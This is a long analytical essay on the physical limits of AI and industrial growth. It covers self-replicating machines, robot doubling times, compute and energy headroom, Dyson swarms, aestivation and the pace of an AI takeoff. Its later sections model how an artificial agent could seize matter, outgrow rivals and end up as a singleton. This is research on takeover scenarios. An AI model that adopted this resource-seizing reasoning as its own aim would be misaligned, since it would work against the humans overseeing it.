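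Freitas assumes a replicator with 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. Unchecked, its descendants could convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours. But the conversion releases heat, so to keep the Earth's average temperature from exceeding 300 K, the swarm has to slow down once it weighs about 5 × 10^10 kilograms, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. It reaches that mass in less than two hours, but the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Limiting the warming to 4 °C would stretch the whole process to about 20 months. Freitas concludes that defenders who watched carefully could notice the heat in time.

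He overstates this protection. For the last doubling he assumes about 5 × 10^23 joules of heat, although he estimates that burning all living matter would release only 10^23. Using the smaller number reduces the 20 months to about four.

Another objection, from Peter McCluskey, is that machines could destroy living things without fully converting them. If they turned a tenth of the matter into copies and left the rest for later, they would release most of the heat after the damage was done. He suggests that destruction could spread ten times faster than Freitas allows. McCluskey is right that heat limits rebuilding more tightly than destruction, so Freitas's calculation is better evidence about how fast machines could build than about how fast they could destroy.

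Heat also gives warning late when the machines multiply quickly. In Freitas's airborne example, machines with a radius of 275 nanometres block all sunlight after two days, and instruments detect the first 1 percent of dimming only three and a half hours before that. More sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier, but defenders would still need their own machines ready for use.

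### Robots that build robots

Industry could also start to copy itself without molecular manufacturing. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, describes three stages that could follow once AI systems can do all cognitive work.

*The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. It estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple the output of firms, and people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. It argues that together these changes could increase physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including building more robots and factories, and the whole system copies itself about once a year with present physical technology. The third stage is nanotechnology.

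The estimate of one year comes from two rough calculations. American manufacturers use buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add in a year, so if all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar call this a little aggressive, but expect AI management to make the doubling two to four times faster. The second calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. For example, a robot that cost $30,000 and did $6,000 worth of work per month would need five months. Davidson and Hadshar also get about five months, but lengthen it to one or two years because robots need factories and tools too. They then halve that because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into building a robot.

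Energy could be a tighter limit than either calculation suggests. If solar panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, a fleet of panels that doubles every year uses most of its output to make more panels and has little left for robots. Industry would need lighter panels or have to burn fuel. Starting from today's 2 × 10^13 watts, power use that doubled every year on fuel or nuclear energy would pass Freitas's heat ceiling in less than six years.

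Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers learn from experience. They guess that the number of robots has to double between one and five times for the doubling time to halve. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take half a year each, and so on. Continued forever, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so the assumption has to fail at some point. Learning cannot reduce the energy needed to make a material below its chemical minimum, and the best steel and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum.

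One estimate, based on how fast animals reproduce, is that machines able to rebuild a whole economy could double in number every few days or weeks at most. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Another estimate is that 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. Solar panels with 20 percent efficiency would have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface to supply that much power, an area nearly equal to all of its land.

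Some critics think these estimates are too cautious. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* asked why biology should set an upper limit, since evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator. That is a fair correction, because animals show that a certain speed is possible but don't rule out faster machines. David Manheim objected to the assumption that workers' abilities follow a normal distribution. If the best workers are many times better than the average, having AI direct workers could raise output by much more than the note's estimate.

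AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots would follow soon after human-level AI, because a system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Such a system would solve the problem of control, but factories would still have to build the robots. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times, natural resource limits, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a tenth of world output that doubled every year would overtake the rest combined in a little over three years.

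Robot production is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling every eight years. It treats the humanoid trend as less reliable because production started from almost nothing. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine, sudden demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. At that pace, the output of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. These figures are based on human managers and workers, so they are a poor guide to what AI systems could achieve. Wartime factories could also draw machine tools, metal and electricity from the rest of the economy, but if the whole economy is doubling, it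 has to produce more of all of these at once.

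## How much room does an artificial agent have to grow?

An AI system can gain effective compute from better software, more efficient chips or more chips. In March 2025, Forethought estimated how much each could add before reaching a physical limit. Together, the gains came to 23 orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth, and 32 using the Sun's entire output. More than half of the smaller total comes from software, for which the estimate is based on a comparison with the human brain rather than a law of physics.

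### AI in 2026

According to NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors performs up to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers. That is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for the whole site, compared with 7 × 10^12 on 8-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^12 on 16-bit numbers. These are peak speeds, and real programs run more slowly.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. All data centres together, including those that do no AI work, use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

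The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited this estimate, so it is at least a year old. Developers rarely publish such figures, so someone has probably done a larger run since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

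### How much better could the software be?

Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing the computation used in AI training with the computation a person uses to learn. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in about 30 years. Forethought expected GPT-6 to need 10^29 FLOP of training, based on extending the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that model thinks as well per operation as a person does, its training was 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, so software could improve by at least that factor.

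The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and brains evolved by blind search under biological constraints. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude to account for this, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

GPT-6 now exists, but the largest published estimate of training compute for any model is still Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times less than Forethought assumed. Grok 4's figure is 500 times the compute in a human lifetime of learning, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more. The range for software improvement then becomes roughly seven to thirteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of about ten. The guess for Mythos 5 gives nearly the same result. Both versions assume that the model performs as well per operation as a person. If it performs less well, its software has more room to improve.

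The human figure is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, implies that a lifetime of learning takes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training could therefore have been between five and 50,000 times less efficient than a person's learning.

The comparison may also leave out most of the brain's training, because evolution may have done much of the work in advance, so that a child only fine-tunes a brain that is already close to finished. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, drew this objection in its comments. Whatever evolution contributed has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, but finding that information could take an enormous search. An AI developer would have to do that search only once, though, and could reuse the result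 in every later model.

The additional four to ten orders of magnitude are the weakest part of the estimate. The range spans a factor of a million, and no experiment has tested it.

### How much better could the chips be?

Forethought's chip estimate assumes that each FLOP erases ten bits at the Landauer limit, which allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Present hardware achieves about 10^13, leaving a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to six. The estimate leaves out Frank's margin of 40 kT for a reliable signal and Carlsmith's 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication. The table shows how much room remains for 8-bit arithmetic when both are included.

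| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Improvement over 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million times |
| 10 erasures at 40 kT | 6 × 10^17 | 60,000 times |
| 512 erasures at 40 kT | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1,200 times |
| Epoch AI's limit for present technology | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120 times |

Reliability alone removes nearly two of Forethought's six orders of magnitude, and a realistic multiplier removes almost two more.

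The last row comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which estimates how energy-efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, can become. The paper adds up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle, so a FLOP takes at least 30 switches, or up to 3,000 with control circuits and other overheads. The paper assumes that each switch turns between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules into heat, or 7 to 240 kT. The low end is optimistic, because a 7 kT signal would fail about one time in a thousand.

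Each switch also charges a wire. Ho and colleagues allowed for wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today, and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7. Capacitance per unit length of wire has hardly changed since 2007, but they still allowed for a tenfold improvement. They ignored leakage, which they found to be negligible in most cases.

They then drew random values from all these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the same chip would reach 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, which reached 1.4 × 10^12. The true limit has about a two-thirds chance of lying between roughly 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

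Chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, they would use up a 207-fold gain in efficiency in 16 years, or by about 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The estimate leaves out reversible logic, optical connections, analogue computing and chips that compute inside their memory, so it does not limit an agent that can develop one of these.

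Computing at the limit would still be very cheap. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a training run of 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 million at the Rubin site's peak efficiency for 4-bit numbers, and about $600,000 at the limit. Ho and colleagues point out that the electricity cost at the limit sets a minimum price for computing, however cheap chips become. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, while five years of electricity for it cost only about $3,000.

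### How much energy could it use?

Forethought estimated that the energy available to AI on Earth could grow by about five orders of magnitude. It assumed that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could increase their share a hundredfold. It then multiplied this by 3,000 to account for covering much more of the Earth with solar panels, which gives a factor of 300,000.

The world uses about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average, so 3,000 times as much is about 10^16 watts. To supply that, solar panels with 20 percent efficiency would have to cover half the planet, including oceans. AI's share would be 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts, at or slightly above Freitas's heat ceiling, though panels over dark surfaces would add little heat. AI data centres could draw 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost 1 percent of the world's electricity, so AI has used some of this room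 for growth since the date of Forethought's data. Between 4.5 and 5 orders of magnitude remain.

Forethought estimates that going from Earth to the whole Sun adds nine orders of magnitude, which is on the low side. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and if collectors turned 30 percent of that into electricity, the supply would be ten orders of magnitude larger than 10^16 watts.

| Source of growth | Forethought (orders of magnitude) | Recalculated |
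|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | About 10 (7 to 13) |
| Chips, present technology | 2 | 2 |
| Chips, near the irreversible limit | 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 4.5 to 5 |
| Energy from the whole Sun | 9 more | 10 more |

With software at its midpoint and chips near the irreversible limit, the total room for growth on Earth falls from 23 orders of magnitude to between 17 and 20. Hardware alone still allows a large increase. If all 30 gigawatts of today's AI capacity ran the newest chips, it could perform about 2 × 10^23 8-bit FLOP per second, as much as 200 million brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each. With 10^15 watts and chips that perform 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^31, more than a million times the combined total for the brains of everyone alive.

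### Uranos, a machine around the Sun

Sandberg's 1999 review includes a design for a *Dyson sphere* called "Uranos", a swarm of solar collectors and computers that surrounds a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It has about 28 times the mass of the Earth and contains most of the matter in its solar system outside the star, apart from hydrogen and helium.

Sandberg gives Uranos a power of 3 × 10^25 watts and a temperature of 395 K, so at the Landauer limit it could erase 7.9 × 10^45 bits per second. He describes this power as 30 percent of the star's output, but it is about 8 percent. At 30 percent, Uranos could erase four times as many bits. He also says Uranos erases 10^22 times as many bits as Zeus, his planet-sized computer, but his figures give a ratio of 3 × 10^13.

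His count of 10^39 processing nodes repeats the error in his design for Zeus. There is only enough matter for about 2 × 10^33 nodes of the size he specifies. At the Landauer limit, each of these nodes could erase about four bits per picosecond step, so Uranos, unlike Zeus, has enough energy to run largely on irreversible logic if it can work close to that limit. At 40 kT per erasure, each node could erase one bit about every 13 steps.

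Signals take 11 minutes on average to travel between distant parts of Uranos, so it is even less unified than Zeus. Sandberg suggests combining the designs by putting cold machines like Zeus in orbit outside the swarm to store information while Uranos does the processing.

A larger swarm would be colder and could erase more bits with each joule. He calculates that the best radius is 629 light-hours, where the swarm would be at 6 K, twice the temperature of the background radiation. His formula gives a rate of about 3.5 × 10^48 bits erased per second, although he reports 1.2 × 10^50. He calls this size far too large to be practical because of the material required and the signal delays.

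### Should an agent wait for a colder universe?

An agent could get the same benefit without building a larger swarm by waiting, because the background radiation of space cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that the temperature will level off at about 3 × 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could perform 10^30 times as many irreversible operations as it could today. They suggested that aliens may be waiting for the universe to cool, which could explain why nobody has seen any.

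Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no need to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else, and the background radiation is only one of the places it can go. Today's universe is full of hot and cold objects that could hold more entropy than they do. A system's *negentropy* is the difference between the most entropy it could hold and the entropy it has, and one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any temperature.

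For example, one joule of heat that flows from a large block at 400 K to another at 300 K can be used to erase up to 9 × 10^19 bits. The joule is still in the cooler block, and if it later flows to something at 3 K, it can be used to erase another 3.4 × 10^22. The total is the same as if the heat had gone straight from 400 K to 3 K, so the early erasures don't reduce it. The agent loses a future gain only if it lets the heat escape into space before space has cooled.

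Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after an agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. Even then, the agent could put off waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated boxes and moving entropy into them. Both sides agree that waiting is worthwhile once the agent has no matter left to make boxes.

The reply is convincing about the thermodynamics, and Bennett and colleagues report that Sandberg confirmed their summary of the original argument was fair. However, both sides simplify by treating the background radiation as an infinitely large heat bath. The radiation also thins as it cools, so machines would lose heat to it more and more slowly. The dispute changes an agent's incentive to grow. In the original argument, an agent gathers resources and then goes dormant for a trillion years, but according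 to the reply, it can keep computing and has an additional reason to seize matter, even matter already at the same temperature as its surroundings.

### What would set the pace of a takeoff?

A *takeoff* is a rise of AI from roughly human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect a shortage of data, electrical power or funding to prevent one. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably not." People learn from far less data than AI models do and run on about 100 watts, so a machine could in principle do the same. The page also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

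The human example is strong evidence about what is possible but gives little indication of timing. Ten orders of magnitude are 33 halvings, which would take 22 years at eight months each. AI systems that do research could speed this up, and a dangerous system might need only a small part of those ten orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore does not require the limits to be as remote as Forethought thinks.

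*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* takes the opposite view, arguing that AI will soon run into limits on chips, algorithms, training data, experiments and the predictability of the world. It compares progress in AI algorithms to progress in methods of sorting a list, where the largest gains came early, between 1956 and 1959. It predicts that AI will level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. Cannell is also sceptical, but because he thinks brains are already close to the limit for conventional hardware.

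The essay is right that growth has to level off, but this doesn't explain why it should level off near the human level. One commenter replied that nerve cells fire at most about 100 times per second and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, neither of which restricts a machine. The essay's hardware forecast has also done badly so far. It predicted that the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would hold AI back from about 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Much of that growth comes from making more chips, which the essay hardly discusses.

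An artificial agent's growth depends on construction and money. If the record for power use at a single data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would match the whole world's current electricity use in about ten years. Grid connections are already too slow for many developers, who plan to build their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that many of these projects are still at an early stage. Epoch AI's older forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, named chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory supply as the main constraints on chip production. It still projected enough chips for training runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030.

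Funding could run out before any of these. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, projects that training systems will cost $140 billion each in 2028 and have about 2,000 times the computing power of those in 2022. If spending then stops growing, computing power will increase only as chips improve, by 1.4 times per year, and the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years. The post extrapolates from human budgets, which an AI system would not depend on if it earned its own money or directed its own factories.

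The main question is how much an AI system can gain from software alone, since better software needs no new power stations or factories. Forethought describes a "software intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rewrite their own software on existing chips. If most of the ten orders of magnitude are available that way, construction will hardly slow a takeoff. But developers need computing power to find better software, because they find it by trying it out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of their computing power on experiments to find the best way to train a model. A fixed stock of chips would therefore slow software research, though nobody knows by how much.

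### Why more compute does not always mean more ability

Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer. Some observers blame its algorithms. Even with good algorithms, each further improvement of the same size tends to take several times as much computing as the one before.

Some problems are hard for any computer. Suppose a planner can find the best combination of many yes-or-no decisions only by checking every combination. Each additional decision doubles the work, so a computer ten orders of magnitude faster can handle just 33 more decisions. All 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's budget would add 106 decisions. For many practical problems, clever methods avoid checking every combination, and an agent often needs only a good plan, not the best one. But Sandberg, who left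 such limits out of his review, thought they might be more fundamental than the physical ones.

Measurement precision limits how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. No amount of computing can make up for the missing precision. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* concludes from this that even a system a thousand times smarter than people could not reliably plan against them. That goes too far, because an agent can correct its plans as events unfold, just as a chess player can win without predicting every move.

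Experiments also take time. If a research project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for cells to grow, an infinitely fast thinker would still need one month, so the project would go only ten times faster. Running independent experiments in parallel helps, and a better scientist would need fewer of them. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has spread quickly there. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics papers in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. An agent that has to test new chips or molecular tools would advance more slowly than one that proves theorems.

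### One agent or many?

Whether one agent ends up with most of the available energy depends largely on how fast its hardware doubles, with faster doubling favouring a single agent. Suppose two agents grow at the same rate, one starts a day earlier, and both expand until they have divided all the sunlight between them. If their factories double every hour, the first is 24 doublings ahead and ends up with about 17 million times as much as the second. If they double once a year, the same head start gives it about 0.2 percent more. Slow doubling also gives rivals time to catch up, trade or fight. The comparison assumes that neither agent can take what the other has built.

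The winner would still have to stay united. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world with one highest decision-maker that can settle all conflicts within it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that civilisations that wait for a colder universe are roughly singletons, because otherwise some members would use the energy early. A singleton doesn't need to be one mind, so the parts of Uranos could form a singleton by obeying common rules.

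Over longer distances, rules have to replace communication altogether, because the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off contact between distant groups of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before the colony ships leave could still hold afterwards, especially if the colonies have built-in ways to enforce them. Any such rules would have to survive for billions of years in machines that can redesign themselves, with no outside authority to correct them.
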